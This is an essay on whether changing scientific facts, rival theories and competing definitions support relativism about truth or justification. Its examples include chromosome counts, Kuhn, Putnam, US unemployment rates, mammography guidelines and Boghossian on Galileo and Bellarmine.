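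Reversals made up 13% of all the trials, but 1,373 of those trials tested new practices, which could not be reversed. Of the 1,644 trials of established practices, 396 (24%) were reversals. Systematic reviews, which assess all the trials on a question, confirmed 209 of the 396 and were inconclusive on 109. The other 78 had no review. Herrera-Perez and colleagues had already removed 19 apparent reversals that reviews contradicted. Reviews therefore contradicted 19 of the 228 apparent reversals (8%) on which they were conclusive.

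This does not mean that a quarter of medicine is useless, because researchers tend to test practices that someone doubts, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. Many trials also have a 20% chance of missing the benefit they were designed to detect, even if it exists.

Some doctors now revise their guidance continuously, which gives a more recent measure of how often it changes. *How frequently should "living" guidelines be updated?* reports on Australia's stroke guidelines, which moved to continual updating in 2017. New studies were added to the evidence summaries for 40 of the 44 topics. The editors changed their recommendations on eight topics and were revising them on another six, but recommendations on almost two thirds of the topics did not change. Recommendations can change without anybody refuting a claim, for instance when stronger evidence turns cautious advice into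 firm advice.

A claim may also stay unchanged because nobody has checked it again. *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* reports that Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, had updated only 37% of its 8,141 reviews of treatments and other interventions at least once. The stability of the stroke guidelines is better evidence, because their editors had new studies on most topics and still left the advice unchanged.

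### From changing facts to relative truth

Such figures seem to support the argument that accepted facts change, so truth changes, so truth is relative. Here is that argument applied to the chromosome count.

1. In 1950 biologists accepted as fact that human cells have 48 chromosomes, and in 1960 they accepted as fact that human cells have 46.
2. So the facts about human chromosomes changed between 1950 and 1960.
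3. A claim is true when it agrees with the facts. So "human cells have 48 chromosomes" was true in 1950 and false in 1960.
4. Human cells did not change in those years. Only biologists' opinions did.
5. So the truth of the claim depended on what biologists accepted, and truth is relative to a community and a period.

Steps 1 and 4 are correct, and hardly anyone would object to the definition in step 3. The mistake is in the move from step 1 to step 2, where "accepted facts" become "facts". Step 2 follows only if we add the premise that whatever a community accepts as fact is a fact. But someone who grants that premise has already granted relativism, so the argument cannot be a reason to believe relativism.

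The extra premise also fits the history badly. Painter's best cells showed 46 chromosomes in 1923, when the accepted number was 48. If 48 had been the true number then, his worst cells would have been more accurate than his best ones. Tjio and Levan would also have had nothing to correct in 1956, since the 40 or so earlier studies would have been right at the time.

A defender might reply that nobody can compare a claim with the bare facts, only with other things that people accept. That concerns how we find out whether a claim is true. A biologist who said in 1950 "everyone accepts 48, but it may be wrong" would have made sense and been right. The extra premise turns that sentence into a contradiction.

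Relativism might still be true for some other reason. A relativist can consistently say that "humans have 48 chromosomes" is true relative to the standards of 1950 and false relative to ours. But the history of revision doesn't especially support that view, because an opponent can explain the same history by saying that people made a mistake and later found it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relativism attracts people partly because it makes sense of differing beliefs without having to explain who is in error. In the chromosome case, overlapping chromosomes and an influential early count explain the error. Whether past errors are a reason to doubt what scientists accept today is a question about evidence, and it arises only if the earlier claims were false.

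### Kuhn and the lack of a common language

Reformulation gives the relativist a better argument, because the two sides may have no shared claim to be right or wrong about. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that rival scientific theories can be incommensurable, meaning they lack a common measure. This is partly because they can use the same words in different senses. Followers of the ancient astronomer Ptolemy counted the Sun and the Moon as planets, but not the Earth. Copernicus's followers classified these bodies differently, and in Kuhn's view they were changing what "planet" meant as well as correcting a mistake about the Sun.

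Kuhn argued that "mass" means different things in Newton's and Einstein's theories. Physicists often say that Newton's laws follow from Einstein's as an approximation at low speeds. Kuhn objected that the derived laws only look like Newton's, because "mass" in them still means Einstein's mass, which, unlike Newton's, can be converted into energy. The argument from here to relativism has four steps. A theoretical term gets its meaning from the laws in which it appears. Theories with different laws therefore give the term different meanings. There is no neutral language in which to state both theories. So nobody can compare them to see which agrees with the facts, and each is true only in its own terms.

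If Newton and Einstein meant entirely different things by their words, they did not contradict each other, any more than two people disagree when one says that banks lend money and the other says that the banks of a river are muddy. This is an obvious difficulty for the argument, because Kuhn was writing about rival theories, which have to conflict over something.

Israel Scheffler, in *Science and Subjectivity* (1967), answered that two speakers can disagree about something they understand differently, as long as they refer to the same thing. In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed an account of how this can happen. People who believed that water was a basic element were talking about the same liquid as chemists who know that it is made of hydrogen and oxygen, because both groups use the word for the liquid in rivers and lakes. In the same way, Painter and Tjio were counting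 the same objects. Most of the dispute over Covid-19 was also real disagreement, since everyone was talking about the same virus and the same patients.

It works less neatly for "mass", since Einstein's physics has two quantities that Newton could have been referring to. Hartry Field proposed in 1973 that Newton's word partially referred to both. A sentence in Newton's language is then true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. "The Earth has more mass than the Moon" is true on both readings. Newton's claim about momentum is true on one and false on the other, so it has no definite truth value. Field's account therefore supports Kuhn in part, but only about sentences that depend on a distinction Newton never drew.

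Philip Kitcher suggested in 1978 that translators can render the same term differently depending on what it refers to in each case. The eighteenth-century chemist Joseph Priestley believed that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, and he called the gas we know as oxygen "dephlogisticated air". Phlogiston does not exist, so the phrase literally describes nothing. But when Priestley reported what it was like to breathe the gas, he was clearly talking about oxygen, and a modern chemist can translate that report and agree with it. Kuhn replied in 1983 that historians who work out what Priestley meant have learned his language rather than translated it, and that rendering his term as "oxygen" in one sentence and as something else in the next hides that it was a single idea to him.

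Kuhn may have been right about translation, but by then his claim was modest. He said that rival theories share most of their vocabulary, and that only a small group of terms, which people have to learn together, resist translation. He also denied that incommensurable theories are incomparable. For example, if the two short sides of a right-angled triangle are each 1 unit long, the longest side is √2, and no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both 1 and √2. The two lengths can still be compared, since √2 is longer than 1 and lies between 1.41 and 1.42.

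The shared vocabulary is enough to test Newton against Einstein. If a machine accelerates an electron from rest through 1 million volts, Newton's formula for energy gives it a speed of almost twice that of light, and Einstein's gives it 94% of the speed of light. Both sides agree that the electron's speed can be measured by timing it over a known distance in the laboratory. William Bertozzi did this in 1964 and found that electrons get close to the speed of light without passing it.

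The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes strong relativism, on which the same belief can be true in one framework and false in another, from weak relativism, on which a truth in one framework may be impossible to express in another. Kuhn's examples support at most the weak kind. If Newton accepted and Einstein rejected the same claim about mass, at least one of them was wrong. If their claims differed because the word had changed its meaning, there was no single claim to be true for Newton and false for Einstein. Strong relativism requires the same claim to exist in both frameworks, which a complete failure of translation would rule out.

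## One world, several correct descriptions

Sharevski and colleagues argued that judging faithfulness requires a plurality of facts, and that this leads to relativism. Whether it does depends on what "plurality of facts" means. The phrase can name at least four theses:

| Thesis | Example |
|---|---|
| Many facts bear on one matter | A hospital has a death rate and a waiting list |
| One matter has several correct descriptions | The same pile of cards is one pack and 52 cards |
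| Different kinds of claim are true in different ways | What makes "water is wet" true may differ in kind from what makes "cruelty is wrong" true |
| Contradictory claims are both true | Human cells have 46 chromosomes, and they do not |

If a single truth means a set of true claims that one person could assert together without contradiction, only the claim that contradictions are true conflicts with it. When many facts are relevant, people can be misled by omission, as they were by the vaccine headline, but the facts are still consistent with each other. The other two theses need more care, because philosophers have used both to attack traditional ideas of truth.

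### True in different ways

The correspondence theory works best for claims about physical things. We can easily say which part of the world makes "the cat is on the mat" true, but it is harder to say what makes "cruelty is wrong" or "that joke is funny" true. Pluralists about truth respond that more than one property can make claims true.

Crispin Wright, in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), starts from platitudes about truth, such as that asserting something means presenting it as true, and that a justified claim may still not be true. Wright holds that any property that fits the platitudes can serve as truth in its own area. One candidate is superassertibility, which a claim has if someone could justify it and the justification would survive any amount of further scrutiny and information. Michael Lynch, in *Truth as One and Many* (2009), compares truth to a job that different properties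 can do. Correspondence might do it for claims about mountains, and coherence with other principles might do it for moral claims.

Christine Tappolet objected in 1997 with this argument: wet cats are funny, this cat is wet, so this cat is funny. The argument is valid, so if its premises are true, its conclusion must be too. But if the premises are true in different ways, it is unclear what kind of truth carries over to the conclusion. If it is some general kind that the premises share, the separate kinds look unnecessary. Lynch accepts the general kind and says that a claim has it by having one of the particular properties, just as different mechanisms can all make something a clock.

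Whoever wins that argument, pluralism doesn't make a claim and its denial both true. Suppose that truth about jokes is superassertibility, so that a claim is true if it has a justification that would survive all further information. "It is funny" and "it is not funny" can't both pass that test by a single set of standards, because each justification would have to survive the other. More likely neither justification would survive, and neither claim would be true. Pluralism does give fact-checkers a reason for caution about some claims. The parents who called a vaccine unnecessary for their daughters were partly making a value judgment, which may not be true or false in the way that a claim about the number of chromosomes is.

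### Three objects or seven

Hilary Putnam's best-known example of several correct descriptions, in *The Many Faces of Realism* (1987), is a tiny world containing three individuals, *x*1, *x*2 and *x*3. Asked how many objects there are, most people would say three, as Putnam has the logician Rudolf Carnap say. But some Polish logicians developed a theory of parts and wholes on which any individuals, however scattered, add up to a further object. They would count seven:

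*x*1, *x*2, *x*3, *x*1 + *x*2, *x*1 + *x*3, *x*2 + *x*3, *x*1 + *x*2 + *x*3.

In general, *n* individuals give 2ⁿ − 1 objects, since each individual is either in a combination or out of it, and the empty combination does not count. Ten individuals give 1,023 objects.

Putnam concluded that neither count is correct until someone has chosen how to use the word "object", a view he called conceptual relativity. He was arguing against the idea that the world consists of a fixed set of objects that exist independently of our minds, and that it has exactly one true and complete description.

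The two logicians don't contradict each other, though. The Polish logician can agree that exactly three objects have no other objects as parts, which is what Carnap meant. Carnap can agree that there are seven ways to pick one or more things from three. Gottlob Frege made a similar point in 1884 when he observed that someone handed a pile of playing cards and asked for "the number" can't answer without knowing whether to count cards or packs. Allowing two correct answers doesn't mean allowing any answer, since "there are five objects" is wrong on either logician's count.

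Some philosophers think this makes the matter too easy. In *Writing the Book of the World* (2011), Theodore Sider argues that one meaning of "there is" fits the structure of reality better than the others. If so, one logician's language could describe the world better even though both speak truly in their own terms. It is hard to see how anyone would find out which, because both logicians predict exactly the same behaviour from the three individuals. A judge of information can leave this question open, because even on Sider's view, nobody has to accept both "three" and "not three" in the same sense.

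### Did we make the stars?

Nelson Goodman went further in *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978), arguing that people make worlds by making descriptions, or "versions", and that there are many worlds if there are any. In one of his examples, "The Sun moves" is true in one frame of reference and false in another. One could object that people are describing one world from different frames, but Goodman thought nobody could say what that world is like apart from every frame.

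Goodman took the same view of stars. People made the Big Dipper a constellation by grouping some stars together and leaving others out. He thought people make a star in much the same way, by drawing a boundary around some matter. He did not think every version is acceptable, and called his position "radical relativism under rigorous restraints". He also agreed that contradictory claims can't both be true in one world, which is partly why he argued for more than one world.

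Paul Boghossian, in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), compares this picture to cutting cookies out of dough:

1. If describing the world gives it its structure, then describing is like cutting dough.
2. Nobody can cut without having something to cut.
3. Whatever is there to be cut must already have some properties of its own.
4. So some facts hold whether or not anyone describes them.

He adds that stars existed long before there were people to make them, and that it is part of our concept of such things that we didn't make them. Disagreement is also a problem, because if one community can construct a fact and another can construct its opposite, a single world would have to be both ways at once.

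Goodman could reject the second premise as Boghossian understands it. He thought people always make worlds from other worlds already on hand, never from raw dough, and he said that the search for a first beginning is "best left to theology". He replied to Israel Scheffler that people make a star older than themselves by making a version that orders time so that the star comes first. This position is consistent but leaves a lot unexplained. For example, better methods for spreading human chromosomes led researchers who expected 48 to count 46. Goodman can say that the version with 48 doesn't fit, but he would then need to explain what it fails to fit.

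Putnam has an easier reply, because he never thought that we made the stars. He can accept Boghossian's conclusion that some facts hold whether or not anyone describes them. But he denies that the dough has a set number of parts independent of any way of counting them. If someone asks what the parts are, any answer will use Carnap's way of counting, the Polish logician's, or some other. Once we have settled how to use "object", Putnam says, the number of objects is no longer a matter of convention. The objection doesn't refute this modest view, which is the one that matters for judging information.

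Carol Rovane's position doesn't fit neatly into the table. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that some truths can't be embraced together even though they don't contradict each other. Her example is a traditional Indian belief that deferring to one's parents is obligatory and an individualist American belief that it is not. Each is true within its own ethical framework, but nobody can adopt both. If the beliefs describe what each framework requires, one person can accept both, though living by both would be difficult. If they are about what people ought to do regardless of framework, they seem simply to contradict each other. Rovane denies that these are the only options, but even if she is right about ethics, it doesn't follow that the same is true of claims about chromosomes or death rates.

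### Two official unemployment rates

Putnam's three individuals are invented, but government statisticians make the same kind of choice when they decide whom to count. Each month the US government surveys about 60,000 households on whether their members are working, and publishes several rates based on the answers. The narrow rate, U-3, is the official unemployment rate. It counts people who had no work in the survey week, were available for work, and had looked for it in the previous four weeks. (People waiting to return from a layoff count even if they haven't looked.) The broad rate, U-6, also includes people who work part time because they can't get full-time work, and "marginally attached" people, who want a job and have looked in the past year but not in the past four weeks.

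The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) gives the figures for October 2026, from which anyone can work out both rates:

| October 2026, in thousands | Narrow rate (U-3) | Broad rate (U-6) |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 7,068 | 7,068 |
| Marginally attached | – | 1,639 |
| Part time, wanting full time | – | 4,840 |
| Total | 7,068 | 13,547 |
| Divided by | 170,683 (labour force) | 172,322 (labour force plus marginally attached) |
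| Rate | 4.1% | 7.9% |

A cashier who works five hours a week and wants forty counts as employed in the narrow unemployment rate but is among the 13.5 million people counted in the broad one, and both descriptions are correct.

The two rates can move in opposite directions. From September to October the narrow rate fell from 4.2% to 4.1%, though the Bureau considered this too small to call a change. The broad rate rose from 7.6% to 7.9%, mostly because 339,000 more people were stuck in part-time work. So one politician could say that unemployment fell and another that it rose, both citing the same official release. But a politician who said that unemployment had nearly doubled in a month, from 4.2% to 7.9%, would be wrong on either definition, although both numbers are official.

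By November the narrow rate had fallen to 4%, according to the Associated Press' *November jobs report* (2026). Marketplace's *The number of part-time workers who want full-time jobs fell in November* (2026) reports that the number of people working part time because they couldn't find full-time work fell by 8% that month. If the number of marginally attached people stayed the same, the two falls would bring the broad rate down to roughly 7.5%.

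Private organisations have their own definitions. *Nearly one in four workers functionally unemployed says Ludwig Institute*, from the Ludwig Institute for Shared Economic Prosperity, puts the "True Rate of Unemployment" for November 2025 at 24.8%. The rate includes jobless people, those who can't find full-time work, and those earning poverty wages, up to $26,000 a year. Someone who works 40 hours a week all year at $12 an hour earns $24,960, so they count as "functionally unemployed". The institute is free to measure this, and low pay may matter more than joblessness for some purposes. But most people don't think of someone with a full-time job as unemployed, so a headline that gave the figure without the definition would mislead them. Calling the rate "true" also wrongly suggests that the official rates are mistaken.

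People can disagree even when they use the same figures. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, and the unemployment rate fell because people left the labour force. Gould, in *A weakening labor market*, calls the jobs report weak and says the rate fell for the "wrong" reasons. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, quotes the economist Carl Weinberg, who found the report "awesomely strong" because most people who want to work already have jobs. Part of the disagreement is about facts, such as why people left the labour force, and better data could settle it. The rest is about whether a healthy labour market is one that adds jobs or one in which few people are looking for them.

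### Mammography at 40 or at 50

Doctors have argued for decades about when women at average risk should start having mammograms, X-rays that look for early breast cancer. In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of independent experts, recommended one every two years from 50 to 74 and left the decision in a woman's forties to her. It relied partly on computer models of what happens to 1,000 women over a lifetime of screening:

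| Per 1,000 women screened every two years until 74 | Starting at 50 | Starting at 40 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer deaths prevented | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| False alarms | 953 | 1,529 | 576 |
| Biopsies that find no cancer | 146 | 213 | 67 |
| Overdiagnosed cancers | 19 | 21 | 2 |

A false alarm is a positive result in a woman without cancer, and one woman can have several. An overdiagnosed cancer is one that would never have harmed her, so treating it only harms her.

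When to start screening depends both on the table and on how many false alarms, with the extra biopsies and overdiagnosis that come with them, a woman thinks are worth causing to prevent one death from breast cancer. If she says 2,000, she should favour starting at 40, because the table gives 576. If she says 200, she should favour 50. Two women can therefore disagree about when to start without either being mistaken about the evidence.

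In 2024 the Task Force changed its recommendation to start at 40 for all women. Using new models, it still estimated that starting earlier would prevent only a little over one death per 1,000 women. It cited rising numbers of breast cancers among women in their forties and the higher death rate among Black women. In 2023, when the change was still a draft, Steven Woloshin and three other researchers objected in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that no new trial of screening in this age group supported it.

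Each side has accused the other of misinforming women. Daniel Kopans, a radiologist who supports screening from 40, published *Misinformation and Facts about Breast Cancer Screening* in 2022. He argues that opponents of screening keep repeating refuted claims, and that nothing about breast cancer changes suddenly at 50. Peter Gøtzsche, a Danish physician who opposes screening at any age, called his 2012 book *Mammography Screening: Truth, Lies and Controversy* and accuses screening's promoters of hiding its harms.

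Some of these accusations are about claims that can be false. A leaflet saying that mammograms have no harms would be misinformation, and so would one saying that studies have shown screening women in their forties never saves a life. But "screening should start at 40" and "screening should start at 50" are recommendations, which depend both on estimates and on how one weighs false alarms against missed cancers. A doctor who weighs them differently from the Task Force can therefore recommend a different age without stating a falsehood.

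The dispute is about facts as well as values, because the estimates are uncertain. When the Task Force's researchers pooled the trials in 2016, they estimated that screening 10,000 women in their forties for ten years would prevent 3 deaths, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 9. Suppose that starting at 40 prevents only a third as many deaths as modelled. Then there would be about 1,700 false alarms for each death prevented, instead of 576. A woman who would accept 2,000 would still favour starting at 40, and one who would accept 200 would still favour 50. But a woman who would accept 1,000 should switch from 40 to 50, even though her values are the same.

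### What a verdict has to specify

A judge who wants to call a claim like these true or false should therefore state which definition they are using. "7.9% of Americans are unemployed" is false if it refers to the official unemployment rate, though 7.9% is the correct figure for the broad rate. If the speaker gave no definition, the judge has to work out which one the audience would have assumed.

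The judge must also state which figures are being compared. Several commentators on the November figures said that the US labour force, the people working or looking for work, had shrunk by a million in a year. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, explains why that is probably wrong. Each January the Bureau adopts new population estimates but doesn't revise its older figures, so a comparison across January mixes two estimates of the population. In an experimental series that applies the new estimates to earlier months too, the labour force grew by 337,000. Both figures come from the Bureau, but they can't both be correct, because the labour force either grew or shrank over the year. The published series doesn't reliably show which.

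Whether something is better, worse, safe enough or too risky depends on values as well as facts. "Mammograms at 40 do more harm than good" is neither definitely true nor definitely false until someone says how bad a false alarm is compared with a death. A fact-checker can check the numbers behind the claim and report how the two harms would have to be weighted for it to be true. If they simply called it false, they would be presenting their own weighting as evidence.

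Once the judge has stated these things, people with different outlooks can check the verdict and should get the same result, provided they trust the same evidence. In *Truth as a Democratic Value*, Lynch distinguishes disagreements over values, over facts, and over which sources and methods to trust for finding out the facts. The mammography dispute involves all three. Kopans thinks the Canadian trials, which found no benefit from screening, were badly run. Gøtzsche considers them among the most reliable and distrusts several of the trials that did find a benefit.

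## Epistemic relativism, premise by premise

Kopans and Gøtzsche read the same breast-screening trials and trusted different ones. They could still argue about which to trust, because both accept that a badly run trial is poor evidence. An epistemic relativist thinks that in some disputes people disagree about the rules of evidence themselves, and that no set of rules is absolutely correct. If so, someone who rejects a fact-checker's rules can ignore the verdict without making a mistake.

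It is easy to confuse this view with three others. Take Tjio and Levan's discovery in 1956 that human cells have 46 chromosomes:

| View | What someone who holds it could say about the count |
|---|---|
| Fallibilism | It justified belief in 46 chromosomes, though it could have turned out wrong |
| Contextualism | Whether it was correct to say that they *knew* the number depended on how much checking the speaker's situation called for |
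| Epistemic relativism | It justified belief in 46 by the rules biologists use, and there is no further fact about whether it really did |
| Relativism about truth | The number itself is 46 relative to one framework and may be different relative to another |

A contextualist might let a quiz contestant say that Tjio and Levan "knew", but not a doctor about to base a diagnosis on their count. Once the speaker's situation is settled, though, the contextualist thinks the sentence is simply true or false. Saying that biologists had good reason to believe in 48 chromosomes in 1950 and have none now isn't relativism either, because their evidence has changed, and that can explain the difference even if the rules for using evidence stay the same. The epistemic relativist holds that justification depends on the rules as well.

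### True for me

Relativism about truth is the older and more radical doctrine. Protagoras, a Greek thinker of the fifth century BC, taught that man is the measure of all things. According to Plato, he meant that things are for each person as they appear to that person, so the same wind can be cold for one and hot for another. In the *Theaetetus*, Plato turned the doctrine against him:

1. Protagoras holds that whatever a person believes is true.
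2. Most people believe that Protagoras's doctrine is false.
3. So Protagoras has to accept that their belief is true.
4. So he has to accept that his doctrine is false.

This works only if "true" means true for everyone. Protagoras can reply that his doctrine is false for his opponents and true for him. But then, as the philosopher Harvey Siegel has argued, it is hard to see what "true for me" adds to "I believe it". It is also unclear why Protagoras would try to convince anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a revised definition, in which a claim is true for someone if they would believe it after reasoning well by their own standards with all the relevant information. People could then be wrong by their own standards, so there would be a reason to argue. But a consistent relativist has to add that what counts as information is relative too, and the difficulty returns.

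Modern relativists mostly avoid the problem by limiting their claim. John MacFarlane, the best known, applies relative truth only to particular kinds of sentence, including those about what someone knows. Suppose you say that you know you have two dollars in your pocket, and a friend objects that you can't rule out that the bills are counterfeit. A contextualist has to say that your claim was true by the relaxed standard you had in mind, so your friend has not contradicted you. MacFarlane thinks this can't be the whole story, because you would feel obliged to defend your claim or withdraw it. In his view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism* explains, a claim's truth depends on the standard of whoever is assessing it, so the same claim can be true as you first assessed it and false as your friend assesses it now.

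*Fear of relativism?* (Wright, 2008) lists other sentences for which philosophers have made proposals of this kind. They include predictions, whose truth might depend on when someone assesses them, and statements about what might be the case, whose truth might depend on what the assessor knows. For example, "the virus might not be airborne" could have been true given what people knew in March 2020, but it would be false given what we know today. The list doesn't include statements about whether the virus *was* airborne or how many chromosomes a cell has. So even if MacFarlane is right, most claims that fact-checkers deal with are true or false in the ordinary way.

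### Galileo, Bellarmine and the grid

The case for relativism about justification is much stronger. Most of the recent discussion starts from a formulation by Paul Boghossian, who rejects the view. An epistemic system, in his sense, is a set of rules about which evidence supports which beliefs. One of ours is roughly that if there seems to be a dog in front of you, and conditions are normal, you have some justification for believing that there is one. In *Fear of Knowledge*, he attributes three claims to the relativist:

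1. There are no absolute facts about which beliefs a piece of evidence justifies.
2. So a judgment about justification can be true only if it means something like "by the epistemic system I accept, this evidence justifies this belief".
3. There are many fundamentally different epistemic systems, and no facts make any of them more correct than the others.

Boghossian explains in *Epistemic Relativism* why the third claim is necessary. Without it, someone could relate every judgment to a system and still think one system was the correct one, which would not be relativism.

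The usual example is the dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, the most important theologian in Rome, over whether the Earth goes round the Sun. In 1610 Galileo began to publish his telescope observations, and it soon became clear that Venus has a full cycle of phases like the Moon's, which suggests that it circles the Sun. In a letter of 1615, Bellarmine accepted Copernicus's model as a way of calculating where the planets would appear but not as a description of the heavens, because the Bible describes the Sun as moving. The following year the Inquisition called the idea of a motionless Sun at the centre of the world heretical, and the Church suspended Copernicus's book.

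Boghossian repeats a story that Bellarmine refused to look through the telescope. *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Galileo* (Vanrie and Van Dyck, 2021) points out that Bellarmine did look, and that he also consulted the Jesuit astronomers in Rome. The true story is better for the relativist, since it means that two intelligent people drew different conclusions from the same observations.

Richard Rorty made the case famous in *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979). He argued that Galileo and Bellarmine each had a "grid" that determined what could count as evidence about the planets. Our grid, which keeps scripture out of astronomy, developed in the later seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, so Bellarmine could not have used it. Rorty thought we call Galileo's standards rational because his side won, and he saw no difference in kind between this dispute and the one between Kerensky and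 Lenin over the future of Russia. His relativism was about what people had good reason to believe, not about whether the Earth goes round the Sun.

Boghossian turned Rorty's remarks into an explicit argument, which he then set out to refute. With its middle steps spelled out, it goes as follows:

1. If there are absolute facts about what justifies what, people must be able, at least in principle, to reach justified beliefs about them.
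2. To justify a belief about which epistemic system is correct, a person has to use some epistemic system.
3. Anyone who uses their own system to show that it is correct is arguing in a circle, and a circular argument justifies nothing.
4. Someone with a fundamentally different system can construct the same kind of circular argument for theirs.
5. So nobody can reach justified beliefs about which system is absolutely correct.
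6. So there are no absolute facts about what justifies what, and justification is relative to a system.

The third step seems to be as much a problem for Galileo as for Bellarmine. Bellarmine would have to defend the Bible's authority by citing the Bible. Galileo relies on eyesight, and nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without at some point looking at or otherwise sensing something. Induction, the practice of expecting regular patterns to continue, has the same problem. Its good record supports it only if we already trust past records as a guide to the future.

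### Can relativists believe their own rules?

Boghossian thinks the relativist's conclusion doesn't make sense. The rule about the dog seems to be a claim about what justifies what, and it doesn't mention any system. A relativist who thinks there are no absolute facts about what justifies what must regard the rule as false. The same goes for every such rule in every system, including the relativist's own, and people can't accept a system while thinking its rules are false.

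The relativist might answer that the rule is incomplete and is short for "according to system C, if there seems to be a dog in front of you, you have some justification for believing it". But system C is just a collection of such rules. If each rule only describes what C contains, it is unclear whether C contains anything.

Boghossian has a similar objection to the claim that no system is more correct than another. Suppose one system includes the rule that evidence *E* justifies believing *p*, and a second includes the denial of that rule. If there are no absolute facts about justification, then *E* does not justify believing *p*. So the second system is more correct than the first on this point.

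Wright replies that Boghossian has left out the most natural relativist position. The relativist can say that "*E* justifies believing *p*" is a complete claim that is true relative to some systems and false relative to others. Boghossian doubts that there are any such claims. If you find "It was hot" written on a blackboard, you can't agree or disagree with it until you know which place and time the writer meant. If I say "it is hot" in New York while you say "it is not hot" in Chicago, we are not disagreeing. MacFarlane would answer that people who reach different verdicts on a claim by their own standards do disagree, since each has to reject what the other accepts. But nobody has to be mistaken in this kind of disagreement.

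Another reply to Boghossian is Martin Kusch's *Epistemic replacement relativism defended* (2010), which takes up a form of relativism modelled on physics. Physicists discovered that nothing simply moves or stays still, and we now say that a train moves relative to the track, but nobody concludes that talk of motion is nonsense. The comparison is imperfect, because an epistemic system, as Boghossian describes it, consists of claims about justification, while a track is just a physical object, so Boghossian's objection has no counterpart for trains.

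I think the relativist does better to treat the rules as policies rather than claims. People can adopt a policy, such as driving on the left, without believing that it is true. The three objections then fail, because a policy isn't true or false. But the relativist then has to give up saying that people with other rules have the facts wrong, just as a British driver can't say that France has the facts about driving wrong.

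The relativist also cannot easily explain why anyone *should* follow the local policy. Boghossian's example is slurping noodles, which is rude in the West, while in Japan it can be rude not to slurp. These local rules have force because nearly everyone accepts a universal rule that visitors should do as their hosts do in such matters. A relativist who says that people ought to form beliefs by their own community's standards is likewise stating a universal rule.

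### An opponent who will not be persuaded

The argument from circularity moves from what people can justify to what is the case. But even though Galileo had no argument that Bellarmine would accept, one of them could still have had better reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an argument of this kind, which Siegel labelled "No Neutrality, Therefore Relativism", and concludes that it is invalid without a further premise connecting the lack of a neutral standard to the truth of relativism.

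The first step of Boghossian's version is meant to fill this gap by ruling out facts about justification that nobody could ever know. Boghossian accepts this step himself, at least for rough versions of the facts, because he sees little interest in standards of good reasoning that reasoners could never discover. Kusch (2016), in *Epistemic Relativism, Scepticism, Pluralism*, relies on that concession. He grants that an argument about what we can justify doesn't by itself show which facts exist. But if absolutists agree that the facts must be accessible, and nobody can access them, then absolutists have reason to think there are none.

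Even so, the argument could lead to scepticism instead of relativism. If circular arguments justify nothing, perhaps none of our beliefs is justified. Steven Hales has argued for relativism by elimination. Two people in a deadlock like Galileo and Bellarmine's can keep arguing until one gives in, compromise, look for an ambiguity, become sceptics or become relativists, and he finds the last option the most satisfactory. J. Adam Carter objects that a view can end a quarrel and still be false. Two neighbours who disagree about where the boundary between their gardens runs could make peace by deciding that there is no boundary, but the land registry might still show one.

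Kusch's better reason for preferring relativism to scepticism is that we obviously know many things, so something must be wrong with the demand for a justification that is free of circles and accidents of upbringing. The relativist drops that demand and settles for justification by the standards we happen to have. But other philosophers drop it without becoming relativists. Some think that chains of reasons can end in beliefs that need no further support, and others think that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone can prove that the process is reliable. Kusch admits that it would be "a tall order" for a relativist to show that each of these alternatives is plausible only in a relativist version.

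### When arguing in a circle is allowed

Boghossian's main reply is to the third step. He holds that people are entitled to use the epistemic system they find themselves with without first proving it correct, which he calls blind entitlement. Nobody could give such a proof in advance, so a person who relies on their eyes without one does nothing wrong. He thinks only a real alternative with an impressive record should shake our trust in our own system, and that Bellarmine's system is not one.

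Relativists can accept most of this. Vanrie and Van Dyck object that Boghossian argues only that we are entitled to use our system, but assumes that we can also show it is absolutely correct. Bellarmine was entitled to start from his system too. So blind entitlement lets us avoid the conclusion that our beliefs are unjustified, but it doesn't show that our rules are better than his.

The fact that people can use a system to find its own faults can be some evidence of this. Biologists used microscopes to correct a chromosome count they had made with microscopes. This was circular, since they corrected looking by more looking, but the result wasn't guaranteed in advance. A rule that the Bible is right whenever anything conflicts with it would pass every test, so passing is no evidence for the rule.

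Kusch doubts that such tests are neutral. His example is the poison oracle of the Azande, a Central African people studied by the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard. A questioner gives poison to a chicken and asks a yes-or-no question, and the answer depends on whether the chicken dies. Howard Sankey, a critic of relativism, proposes testing the oracle on questions with known answers, such as what the weather turned out to be, and expects it to do badly. Kusch replies that the Azande also use it to settle quarrels. If the oracle declares that someone has bewitched a neighbour, the accused makes amends and the two reconcile. Judged by how well it settles quarrels, the oracle may be reliable even if its weather forecasts are no better than chance.

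Kusch is right that people have to decide what they want from a method before they can test it. But his example doesn't contain two conflicting answers to the same question. The oracle may be excellent at reconciling neighbours and useless at forecasting rain, and an Azande elder and a meteorologist could agree on that. The example would support relativism only if the two disagreed about whether it had rained and shared no way of finding out.

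### How far apart were Galileo and Bellarmine?

The fourth step requires a fundamentally different system, and Boghossian denies that Bellarmine had one. Bellarmine read the Bible with his eyes, expected it to contain the same words the next day, and used logic to work out what followed from them. So he accepted observation, induction and deduction, as Galileo did. According to Boghossian, his trust in scripture was a derived rule, based on the belief that there was ordinary evidence for the Bible's divine origin. Two people who share their basic rules can examine that evidence together. If instead Bellarmine's trust in scripture was basic, Boghossian thinks his system was arbitrary, since he used his eyes to see that the Sun was shining but refused to use observation to settle how the heavens are arranged.

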